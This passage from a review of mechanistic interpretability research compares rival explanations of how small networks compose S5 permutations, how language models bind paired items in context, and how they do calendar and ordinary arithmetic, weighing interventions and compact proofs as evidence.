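The ReLU part is the weight of each pair, and it is zero when b and b′ are the same arrow. The part in square brackets measures how closely b′ lines up with b after the matrix has moved it, and the minus sign turns this into a penalty. If z = xy, then x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves every arrow in place, so b′ lines up exactly with b only when they are the same arrow, and those pairs have zero weight. If z is wrong, the matrix moves at least one arrow onto a different one. For the triangle, this always lines up some pair with a positive weight and lowers the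 score, as long as a has a different dot product with each arrow.

Suppose the arrows have length 1, and their dot products with a are 1, 0 and −1, as with v in the coset example. Three ordered pairs then have positive weights: 1, 1 and 2. Different arrows have a dot product of −½, so the right answer scores (1 + 1 + 2)/2 = 2. Two wrong answers line up one pair of weight 1 and score 0.5, and the other three score −1.

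Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's table has this form exactly when it fits both earlier descriptions, meaning that it uses one irreducible representation and is constant on cosets. They add a relation between neurons, requiring all of them to use the same a and every pair of arrows to have a neuron.

This also explains why networks learn the standard representation of S5 much more often than the group's other four-dimensional irreducible representation, a difference that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The standard representation permutes a set of 5 arrows and so needs 25 neurons. The other needs at least 10 arrows, and therefore at least 100 of the hidden layer's 128 neurons.

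### The coset interventions on a network without cosets

Stander and colleagues also tested their account by intervening on the networks. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on 128 networks trained to add two numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the trivial ones, so the networks cannot use the coset method.

| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
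|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the tables for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs in one table | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs in both tables | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention had the same kind of effect on both tasks, so the S5 results are weak evidence for cosets. Stander and colleagues were struck that replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the S5 networks' loss even further, and they counted this against the matrix account. But the permuted-vector formula also predicts it. ReLU(t) equals t/2 + |t|/2, and the t/2 terms cancel in the sum over all pairs. Using |t| therefore doubles the scores, which makes a network that is already right more confident and so lowers its loss.

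The modulo-53 networks may be a less clean null model than they seem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks trained on modular addition use "approximate cosets", which play a similar role to exact cosets where those do not exist. If this is right, the comparison shows only that the interventions cannot distinguish exact cosets from approximate ones.

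### Proofs as a measure of explanations

Wu and colleagues also compared the accounts by how much each helps to prove that a network is accurate. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach. A verifier is a program that takes a network and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can produce a useless bound, such as 0%, but never a wrong one. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, but a good explanation should allow a guarantee almost as high with much less computation.

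Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the models attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of it | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

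The proof in the second row needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input. The guarantees fall because the verifier must use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. This is like an ablation that sets each unexplained part to its most harmful value. Small unexplained errors in different parts of a network usually partly cancel, but the proof must cover the case where they all add up.

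Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs because these proofs assess accuracy and simplicity together, with simplicity measured by proof length. Jaburi also worked on the permuted-vector account.

For the S5 networks, the verifier works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It finds the idealised network's margin, meaning the right answer's lead over the runner-up.
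3. For each x and y, it uses the differences in weights to calculate how much of this lead the real network could lose.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible loss.

In the triangle example, the margin is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the real network must be right on every question where it could lose less than 1.5 of that margin. The permuted-vector formula saves time in the second step because it depends on x, y and z only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹. The margin is therefore the same for every question, and running the idealised network once is enough to find it.

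### The results on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. Their verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to run every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, and most of its accuracy bounds were close to either 100% or zero.

On inspection, 55 of the 100 networks fitted the permuted-vector account, and their average bound was 91.7%. The average over all 100 was 50.4%, so the bounds for the other 45 averaged close to 0%. In those networks, either the vector a differed between neurons or some pairs of arrows had no neuron.

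The verifier for the coset account returned 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues describe no verifier for the matrix account. That account does not specify how ReLU does the multiplication, so it is not enough to build a complete idealised network.

The high bounds are strong evidence for the permuted-vector account in the networks that achieved them. The verifier compares the real weights with the idealised ones, so a network that found the right answers in some other way would be unlikely to receive a high bound.

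The comparison with the coset account is less secure, because Wu and colleagues wrote both verifiers. The coset account does not fix the sizes of a neuron's values, so they had to fill in the missing details. Their verifier for this account uses only the smallest total activation that the neurons testing a coset produce for any product outside it. In the triangle example, the neuron and its partner have a total activation of 1 or 2 outside the coset, so the verifier would always use 1. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. They also trained separate networks without a bias term, since the coset account does not mention one, but the bounds were still zero.

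Someone who favoured the coset account might write a better verifier. To get a high bound, though, they would probably have to specify how the values in different neurons are related, a detail that the permuted-vector account adds. The zero bounds are therefore better evidence that the coset account is incomplete than that it is false, and Wu and colleagues say that a poor bound is not strong evidence against an explanation. The comparison would be fairer if each team wrote its own verifier, with the same limit on computing time, before anyone saw the results.

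The 45 networks that do not fit the permuted-vector account are also a problem for any claim that it explains how networks learn this task. They give the right answers too, and their neurons still match both earlier descriptions, which therefore remain the best available for nearly half the networks. The share that did not fit was 48% for S4 (the permutations of four items) and 78% for A5 (a group of 60 permutations of five items). Wu and colleagues see these failures as a point in favour of compact proofs, because the low bounds showed them which networks they did not yet understand.

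The gain in speed is also modest. In theory, the work grows with the square of the group's size instead of its cube, but for a group of 120 elements the measured speedup was only threefold. The 0.75 seconds also leaves out the time needed to find the arrows in each network. That search was unreliable, so Wu and colleagues ran it several times per network and kept the explanation with the highest bound. Choosing the highest is legitimate because every bound is valid, but with the repeated searches included, explaining a network and then verifying it could take longer than testing every input.

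### Later work on these networks and on proofs

Newer research supports parts of each account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that under simplified training each neuron almost always settles on a single irreducible representation. It also proves a relation between the neuron's three lookup tables that Wu and colleagues had found by inspecting networks. The theorem covers any finite group, but the proof assumes that the network squares each neuron's input instead of applying ReLU and sees every pair in training. The theorem does not require the vectors to belong to a finite set that the group permutes, so it gives no reason to expect cosets.

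It also leaves open why networks learn some representations more often than others. In experiments on S4, He and colleagues found that networks learned representations with larger matrices more often, because random starting weights contain more of them. Wu and colleagues had instead linked how often networks learn a representation to the number of neurons it requires. The two studies used different activation functions and training methods, so each explanation could be right in its own setting.

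*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the matrix account to transformers that learn multiplication modulo certain numbers. This operation does not form a group because zero, for example, has no inverse. The inputs divide into separate classes, and within each class a version of the matrix account explains a substantial fraction of the scores.

The coset explanation has passed a more direct test. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) studies recurrent networks that read a series of permutations one at a time and track their product. The experiments on A5 examined a stage at which the networks tracked only which of 20 cosets the product belonged to. When the researchers copied a layer's state from one run into a second run, the second run's later predictions followed the first run's coset. When they copied everything except the directions that carried the coset, 89.1–99.9% of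 predictions kept the second run's coset.

For one of these networks, the paper plots the average states for the 20 cosets as points in three dimensions. A5 has a three-dimensional representation that permutes the 20 corners of a dodecahedron, so this result may also fit the permuted-vector account. Wu and colleagues had found the 12 corners of an icosahedron in the weights of a network trained on A5.

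Compact proofs are much harder to obtain for language models. Researchers have so far had to write a proof by hand for each kind of model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct many layers at once. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave useful bounds for individual layers but not for the whole model, because the possible error in each layer carries over into the next and grows.

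## Three hypotheses about how language models retrieve paired items

Researchers can compare an explanation directly with the weights of the networks that multiply permutations, because those networks are small. With a large language model, they usually have to rely on interventions. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) chose the inputs for their interventions so that three rival explanations would each predict a different word. They wanted to know how a model that has read "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" answers "Who loves pie?" The model must connect Ann with pie as it reads, which researchers call binding, and later use that connection to find her name.

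### Position, word and pointer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote each hypothesis as a small structural causal model with one intermediate variable, which holds whatever the language model uses to look up the answer in the list.

- **Position:** the variable holds the place of the relevant pair, which is 2 for "Who loves pie?" The model outputs the person in the second pair.
- **Word:** the variable holds the word from the question, "pie". The model finds the pair that contains it and outputs the other member.
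- **Pointer:** the variable holds a reference to the answer, "Ann". The model finds that word in the list and outputs it.

A model might need the pointer because the activations at each word can draw only on that word and earlier ones. In "Ann loves pie", the activations at "Ann" contain nothing about pie, so a search for the person stored with "pie" would fail. But the activations at "pie" can hold a pointer back to "Ann", which the model can retrieve when the question mentions pie. The problem does not arise for "What does Ann love?", because the activations at "pie" can record that it came after "Ann".

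### Two lists and four possible answers

All three hypotheses predict the right answer on ordinary inputs. To distinguish them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues paired each original prompt with a counterfactual one, as in this example.

| Prompt | List | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Counterfactual | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

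They copied the activations at the end of the counterfactual prompt into the same position in the original run. The model then searched the original list using information from the counterfactual question.

| Hypothesis | What the patch carries over | What it finds in the original list | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 2, because Ann is second in the counterfactual list | The second pair, Joe–jam | jam |
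| Word | "Ann" | Ann's pair, Ann–ale | ale |
| Pointer | A reference to "pie" | The word "pie" | pie |
| The patch has no effect | Nothing | Tim's pair, Tim–tea | tea |

The counterfactual list has to change both Ann's place and her food, as the list in the example does, for the three hypotheses to predict different answers. If the researchers had kept the original list and only changed the question to Ann, all three would have predicted "ale". If they had moved Ann and her ale to second place, the position hypothesis would have predicted a different food, but the word and pointer hypotheses would both have predicted "ale". If they had left Ann in first place and given her pie, the pointer hypothesis would have predicted "pie", but the position and word hypotheses would both have predicted "ale".

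### Results for lists of up to 20 groups

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all nine on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians at a festival, and ran Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on eight more. The lists had between 3 and 20 groups, and in nine of the ten tasks each group had three members, such as a musician, a style and an instrument.

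With 20 groups, position almost alone determined the answer when it indicated the beginning or end of the list. When it indicated the middle of the list, it correctly predicted only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers, and the word and pointer hypotheses predicted many of the others. The pointer hypothesis did better when the answer came first in its group, the word hypothesis did better when it came last, and both contributed when it was in between. This is the pattern to expect if models can only draw on earlier words, so it is good evidence that word and pointer are separate mechanisms. The results for the other models were similar.

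Many answers from the middle of the list matched none of the hypotheses but clustered around the group predicted by position. The model seems to track position only approximately there, so it may choose the ninth or eleventh group instead of the tenth. The 20% figure counts only exact matches, so it understates how much position matters.

### A pointer or the answer itself

In the example, the pointer hypothesis predicts "pie", but a more mundane explanation predicts it too. If the model had already retrieved the answer by the time the researchers copied the activations, the patch would carry over the answer itself.

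Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested these possibilities by replacing "pie" in the counterfactual list with "cod", a word that does not appear in the original list. If the answer were copied, the model would output "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would match nothing in the original list. At the layer used in the main experiments, the model did not output "cod" and instead relied on its imprecise information about position.

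A model might also suppress words that are missing from the list. To check this, the researchers patched one layer later, and the model did output "cod". This check would miss a filter that operated only in that layer, but it is simpler to suppose that the model looks up the answer there.

They also traced where the information comes from in Gemma-2-2B by blocking attention between particular words. When the answer came first in its pair, accuracy fell to 6% after they stopped the key word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence in the list and to the token just after it. When the answer came last, accuracy was still 90% after they stopped the key word from attending to any of the listed items. This fits the hypotheses, since the model must fetch a pointer from the list but can take the word straight from the question.

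A similar one-word change helped with a dispute about how models treat false statements. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used prompts that state a falsehood, such as that Australia's official language is Indonesian, and then repeat the start of the sentence for the model to complete. Certain attention heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B make the true answer more likely. These heads might suppress statements that the model treats as false, or they might suppress copying of any kind. Both hypotheses predict that strengthening the heads produces more true answers, so the original prompts cannot distinguish between them.

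Campregher and colleagues therefore put the true statement into the prompt. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should make little difference. But multiplying their attention by ten reduced the share of true answers to below 70% in both models, which suggests that the heads suppress copying in general. Strengthening random heads by the same amount had hardly changed GPT-2's answers to the original prompts, so general damage to the network is less likely to explain the drop.

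### A formula with all three mechanisms

No single hypothesis predicted the models' answers throughout the list, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues added the three together. Suppose that position picks out group p, the word picks out group k and the pointer picks out group r. The score of the candidate answer in group i is then

score(i) = w × N(i; p, σ(p)²) + u(k) × [i = k] + v(r) × [i = r].

N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ(p) depends on where p is in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The word and the pointer each raise the score of a single group, while position also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. For 20 groups, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers: w, three that set the width of the curve, and 20 each for u and v.

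The researchers ran 150 interventions for each of the 20³ = 8,000 combinations of p, k and r, and averaged the network's probabilities over each set of 150. They fitted the formula on 70% of the combinations and tested it on held-out combinations. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B on the music task. A score of 1 means that the predicted and actual probabilities are identical, and 0 means that they do not overlap.

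| Explanation | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without word | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

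Leaving out the word does the most harm when the answer comes last, and leaving out the pointer does the most harm when the answer comes first. Position matters in every case. On Qwen2.5-7B, the other model the researchers fitted the formula to, the full formula scored between 0.92 and 0.95.

The 0.95 is an average of one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, not an accuracy of 95%. This measure can give high scores to fairly inaccurate predictions. If a network gave two words 50% each, an explanation that predicted 75% and 25% would score 0.95. Predicting equal probability for every group scores 0.50 on average. The formula also predicts average probabilities over 150 runs, which is easier than predicting the answer to a particular prompt.

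The older view, exact position, averages only 0.44, mainly because it puts all the probability on one group, which the measure penalises heavily. Blurred position averages 0.76 on its own. More than half of the improvement from 0.44 to 0.95 therefore comes from a more realistic account of position, and the rest from adding the word and pointer.

### Why short lists had favoured position

Earlier researchers had good evidence that position matters. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposed that models attach a shared abstract tag to the members of a pair. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, then found directions in the activations that encode the order of the pairs. When they edited activations along these directions, models tended to match items with the wrong partners. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track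 Beliefs* (2025) describes similar labels, which mark a character or an object as the first or second of its type, regardless of name.

These experiments show that position affects the answer, but they do not rule out other influences. Several used lists of only two or three groups. Such lists have at most one middle group, so they mostly tested the position hypothesis at the ends of the list, where it works best. Some of these studies also asked only about the last member of each group, for which the pointer matters little. In two studies that used lists of seven groups, position alone predicted the models' behaviour less well.

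Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated their test with every list length from 3 to 20 and found that position became steadily less reliable in the middle of the list as the list grew. Longer lists also make longer texts, so to test whether text length was the cause, they padded the shorter lists with filler sentences until they were as long as a list of 20 groups. The results hardly changed, so the number of groups seems to matter more than the length of the text.

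Much heavier padding, about 10,000 tokens of filler, weakened the word mechanism and blurred position so much that it carried almost no information in the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long documents.

### What a mixture explains

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* uses one of two kinds of mixture, in which each input gets one algorithm. The test case was a version of GPT-2 small that adds three numbers. In the model's middle layers, the first two numbers were already added for some inputs but not for others. The method assigns inputs to the partial sum that fits them and may leave some inputs unexplained. A researcher can choose between explaining many inputs roughly and explaining fewer accurately.

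In the formula for paired items, all three mechanisms contribute to every answer. The averaged scores show a separate bump at each of the three groups, but that could also happen if the model used position on some prompts and the word on others. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from inside single attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. The heads had separate sets of directions for position and for the word. Swapping either set between the right item and a wrong one moved some of the head's attention to the wrong item, and swapping both moved most of it. Random directions had almost no effect. In an example sentence, both signals contributed to the same head's scores, so at least these two mechanisms can work together on one prompt.

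A mixture always fits the data used to build it at least as well as any of its parts, because setting the other parts' weights to zero reduces the mixture to that part. The important evidence therefore comes from the scores on unseen combinations and from the versions with a mechanism removed. This evidence supports all three mechanisms, though not all three for every kind of question.

The weights also describe an artificial situation, because position, word and pointer all lead to the same group in an ordinary run and disagree only under patching. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues arranged for position to agree with either the word or the pointer, the model consistently gave the answer the two agreed on. The weights show which mechanism prevails in a conflict, but not which one the model depends on for an ordinary correct answer, where the mechanisms may be redundant, like the two pathways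 in the OR network.

### The mixture in newer models

The proportions depend on how a model is built. Most language models use a method called RoPE in every layer to tell how far apart two words are, but some newer hybrids vary it between layers or leave it out of some. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the same patching test on 13 standard models and nine hybrids. Position predicted the most answers in every standard model, while either word or pointer did in every hybrid. The share of answers that position predicted ranged from 46% in Qwen2.5-72B to 13% in Gemma-4-12B, although the patch had no effect 40% of the time in Gemma-4-12B.

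These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models with the same training settings. The first used RoPE and full-range attention in every layer. In the second, half of the layers could attend only to the previous 128 tokens. The third had the same short-range layers but no RoPE in the others. The ratio of position answers to word and pointer answers was 0.30 in the first, 0.40 in the second and 0.14 in the third, so removing RoPE seems to have reduced the share of position answers. Even the first model gave the word answer far more often than the position answer (57% against 18%), so RoPE alone does not make position the leading mechanism.

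They then used the mixture to make a new prediction, that a model which relies heavily on words should struggle when several entries have similar labels. The researchers hid four entries in a long text, labelled each with four words, and asked the models for one entry. When the labels had no words in common, the first model found the right entry 97% of the time and the third 88%. When they had two words in common, the figures were 85% and 57%. The prediction was right, but the second model also fell to 75%, although it relied on position at least as much as the first. The balance between mechanisms can therefore be only part of the explanation.

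Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, tested the position hypothesis using models' ordinary mistakes, without patching. An item's place in the list helped predict whether a model would recall it correctly. A rival account, in which models confuse items whose activations overlap, added almost nothing to that prediction. But recall was best for early items and did not improve again at the end of the list, perhaps because the researchers put 256 tokens of filler before the question. They also show that recall scores alone cannot identify a mechanism, because any recall curve fits a model that forgets some of the pairs equally as well as one that keeps them all but sometimes fails to find the right one.

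The wording of the prompt may matter too. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a similar blurring of position when a prompt describes someone removing objects from boxes. The effect was much weaker, and possibly absent, when the prompt began with two worked examples.

Describing an item's position may take more than one number. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used texts that state several facts about each person, such as their birthplace and current home. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the activations for each fact lay on a grid, with one direction for the person and another for the type of fact. Shifting an activation along either direction changed the answer to match the new position. The researchers phrased their questions as analogies so that the models could not succeed by matching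 words. The results therefore show that models can use such a grid, but not how much they rely on it for ordinary questions.

The list of hypotheses may be missing other mechanisms. *Slot Machines* (2026) describes models that store the traits of the current item and of the previous one in separate parts of the same word's activations. In the 22 models that Enouen and Galhotra tested, between 6.5% and 43% of answers after patching matched neither the original answer nor the prediction of any of the three hypotheses. Some of these are probably near misses caused by blurred position. The share was close to half in two further models, RecurrentGemma-2B and Granite-4.0-H-1B, which replace many of their attention layers with a different kind of memory. Enouen and Galhotra leave open whether those models use a fourth mechanism or are too small to do the task in the usual way.

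## Rival accounts of how language models do arithmetic

In the activations of several language models, the months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. This suggests that a model finds "four months after January" by moving a third of the way around the circle. But the shape of the activations does not determine how a network uses them, and at least one model seems to do calendar sums differently. Researchers also disagree about ordinary addition, which one team explained by a helix of numbers and another by a collection of rules of thumb.

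In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent weekdays and months as points on circles. To test whether Mistral and Llama use these circles for arithmetic, they edited the activations at the word for the starting day or month. For example, they moved Monday's point to Thursday's position and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

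The edit shows that the models get the starting day from the circle, but it doesn't show that they compute the answer by rotation, since any algorithm needs the starting day. GPT-2 had circles too, but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about what guessing would give.

### One calendar sum under two algorithms

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months, weekdays and hours. The table shows how the model would work out the answer to "What month is six months after August?" under each of the two main hypotheses.

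| Step | Rotation around the year | Base-10 addition, then conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Read "August" | 240° (January is 30°) | 8 |
| Read "six months" | A turn of 180° | 6 |
| Combine them | 420°, the same as 60° | 14 |
| Name the month | February | 14 − 12 = 2, so February |

Rotation and base-10 addition always give the same answer, but rotation never produces an intermediate sum such as 14. It ends at March's position for both "two months after January" and "seven months after August", whereas base-10 addition first gives sums of 3 and 15.

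The base-10 account also uses circles, with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions. For example, 8 plus 6 lands on 4 on the ten-position circle and on "even" on the two-position circle. Together, the six circles identify the sum as 14. Both hypotheses therefore involve rotation, but they differ on whether the model uses a circle with twelve positions.

### Copying a sum between months and numbers

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search at the last word of the prompt to look for the starting month, the number to add and the answer. Each occupied a subspace of 8 to 16 dimensions out of 4,096. The two inputs were present just before the MLP in layer 18, and the answer appeared just after it. On new pairs of prompts, interchange-intervention accuracy was between 85% and 99% for the three calendar and clock tasks. For ordinary addition, it was 97% for the answer but only 62–64% for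 the inputs.

These scores show where the calculation happens, but they don't support one algorithm over the other, because both include the same three variables. The evidence against rotation comes from copying activations between tasks. When the researchers copied the answer subspace from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. Over 60% of such patches produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100. Patches from questions with the same answer month but different sums, such as 3 and 15, produced different numbers, which a circle of twelve months could not explain because both sums fall at the same point on it.

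The patch might instead have carried the 8 and the 6, and the model might then have added them while processing the addition prompt. This is unlikely, because interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the starting month drops by about 80 points after layer 18.

The extra 100 is also informative, because all six base-10 periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. If the patch carries only these circles, the model cannot distinguish the two numbers. With a circle of period 12, it would instead have confused 14 with 26.

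Copying in the other direction, from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, made the model answer "February". This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly unaided. Accuracy was at least 40% on all three tasks. Feucht and colleagues report no matching score for the rotation algorithm, so the comparison depends on results that rotation cannot explain rather than on the two algorithms' scores.

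They also looked for the twelve-month circle at the last word and could not reliably find it until layers 22–25, well after the answer had appeared. This is weaker evidence, since they searched only the five directions in which the activations vary most and could have missed a fainter circle.

The model's mistakes fit the two-step account. It correctly answered every month question with a sum of 12 or less, but only 55% of those that passed December. Large offsets only partly explain the drop, because the published figures imply an accuracy of about 67% on questions that pass December with offsets of up to twelve months. When the model answered wrongly, 63% of patches into an addition prompt still produced the right sum, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". In these cases, the model had apparently added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month. The weakness may depend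 on the prompt or model version, however, because Engels and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly with different wording.

### Twenty-eight neurons and an odd week

Feucht and colleagues looked for the neurons that do the adding by selecting those in layer 18 that write mainly to the answer subspace for addition. They found 28, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP neurons. They measured accuracy with these 28 set to zero, and again with all the layer's other MLP neurons set to zero instead.

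| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 | With only the 28 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months (adding up to 12) | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays (adding up to 7) | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours (adding up to 24) | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition (numbers up to 100) | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

Removing the 28 neurons lowers accuracy far more than removing thousands of others, so they clearly matter to all four tasks. But accuracy without them is still well above guessing, so other layers or neurons must also contribute. These results don't rule out a small contribution from rotation.

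Weekdays fit the account less neatly. The patching results made sense only if the model counts Monday as 5. When the researchers edited the base-10 circles directly, counting Saturday as 0 worked best, and they had no good explanation for this. The two numberings agree apart from the tens digit, since Saturday is 10 when Monday is 5. The weekday edits used only circles of 2, 5 and 10, which cannot distinguish 10 from 0. Still, the researchers chose both numberings after seeing the results. Months are a better test than weekdays, and also better than hours, which already appear as numerals in the prompt.

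To control the answer by editing the circles, the researchers had to make them ten times their usual size, and even then the edit mostly failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". Later layers seem to use information that these circles do not contain.

### A bag of heuristics

The dispute over ordinary addition began with *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J add, subtract, multiply and divide. It concluded that the models combine many simple rules, or heuristics, rather than using a single algorithm. For 27 + 35, one neuron might add support for answers between 55 and 70, another for answers that end in 2, and another for even answers. No one rule is enough to determine the answer, but together they give 62 the most support.

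The researchers used patching to identify a circuit in Llama3-8B with an average faithfulness of 0.96, but that score doesn't show whether the circuit uses heuristics. To test for heuristics, they took the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers and compared the prompts that activated each neuron with those to which a heuristic should apply. For 91% of the neurons, at least one heuristic matched well enough to pass their threshold. This figure would be easier to interpret alongside the share of unimportant neurons that pass the same test.

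To test whether the heuristics matter, the researchers removed all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on prompts to which the heuristic applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it usually fell less on other prompts. Removing neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same prompt reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply.

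They had predicted that the model would make mistakes where too few heuristics applied, but the prompts it got wrong had more applicable heuristics on average than those it got right. The heuristics did give the correct answer slightly more total support on the prompts the model got right.

### A helix of numbers

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. It modelled the activations for a number a as a linear function of nine values: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The a term gives a straight line and the cosine and sine pairs give circles, which together make a generalised helix.

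"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that models represent numbers as positions on several circles and add by rotating them, as small networks trained on modular addition can do. For 27 + 35, the ten-position circle turns 5 places from 7 to reach 2, and the hundred-position circle turns 35 places from 27 to reach 62. The hundred-position circle would be enough if the activations were perfectly precise, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so the smaller circles help to separate them.

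In GPT-J, the researchers replaced the activations for one number with the values given by the helix formula. At the best layer, this raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, which is 86% of the 8.34 increase produced by the real activations. Using the nine directions in which the activations vary most recovered 73% of that increase, and using a nine-term polynomial recovered 37%. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no useful effect, so the formula is not so flexible that it would fit any data.

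They then modelled the inputs to about 4,600 important neurons with periodic functions of a, b and a + b. Replacing the real inputs with the modelled ones kept roughly 75% of the performance. Neurons in layers 14–18 mostly read the helices for a and b, and those in later layers mostly read a helix for a + b.

These results are good evidence for the helix but weaker evidence for rotation, because a model that represents every number on a helix will produce a helix for the answer however it adds. To rotate a circle, the network must compute products such as cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that calculation. They also say that rotation may be one of several methods a model uses, and that the helix for the answer mattered less in Llama than in the other two models.

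### Whether both accounts can be true

The two accounts partly describe the same neurons in different words. A neuron that responds to even answers follows a heuristic and also has a period of 2. *Modular Arithmetic*, a 2025 study of Llama 3 8B, gives the example of a neuron that responds when the answer ends in 6, a heuristic with a period of 10. Under either account, removing such a neuron should hurt performance on the prompts to which its heuristic applies, so the removal experiments do not distinguish between them.

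The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B show how the accounts could be compatible. Each neuron responds to simple patterns in the inputs, as a heuristic would, but the neurons form groups that share a period. Within a group, the outputs add up to a direction that points to the right position on one circle. Removing only the two neurons with a period of 2 made the model more likely to choose a neighbouring number of the wrong parity. Feucht and colleagues also found that, on the calendar and clock tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one input through each of two channels and multiply them. Rotation requires this kind of operation, but none of the neurons separated the inputs this way in ordinary addition.

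Researchers still disagree about how the computation is organised. Nikankin and colleagues call the circles a partial view and describe an unordered collection of rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe two stages, in which middle layers build the answer's helix and later layers read it. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) interprets the research on addition as evidence of several interacting mechanisms.

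Different models may also do arithmetic differently. Gemma-2-9B reads numbers one digit at a time, so it must combine the digits somehow, which GPT-J does not need to do. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that when models learn addition from scratch, how the text is split into tokens determines whether circles appear. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the resulting representations vary with the training procedure.

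### Curved shapes and straight-line comparisons

Comparing numbers is a clearer case of a model ignoring most of the shape of its representations. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. The numbers lay along a curve in the activations, but copying only the component of the activations along one straight direction could change the model's answer. The model combined the two numbers on a flat plane. One group of neurons compared them within limited ranges, and another combined the results.

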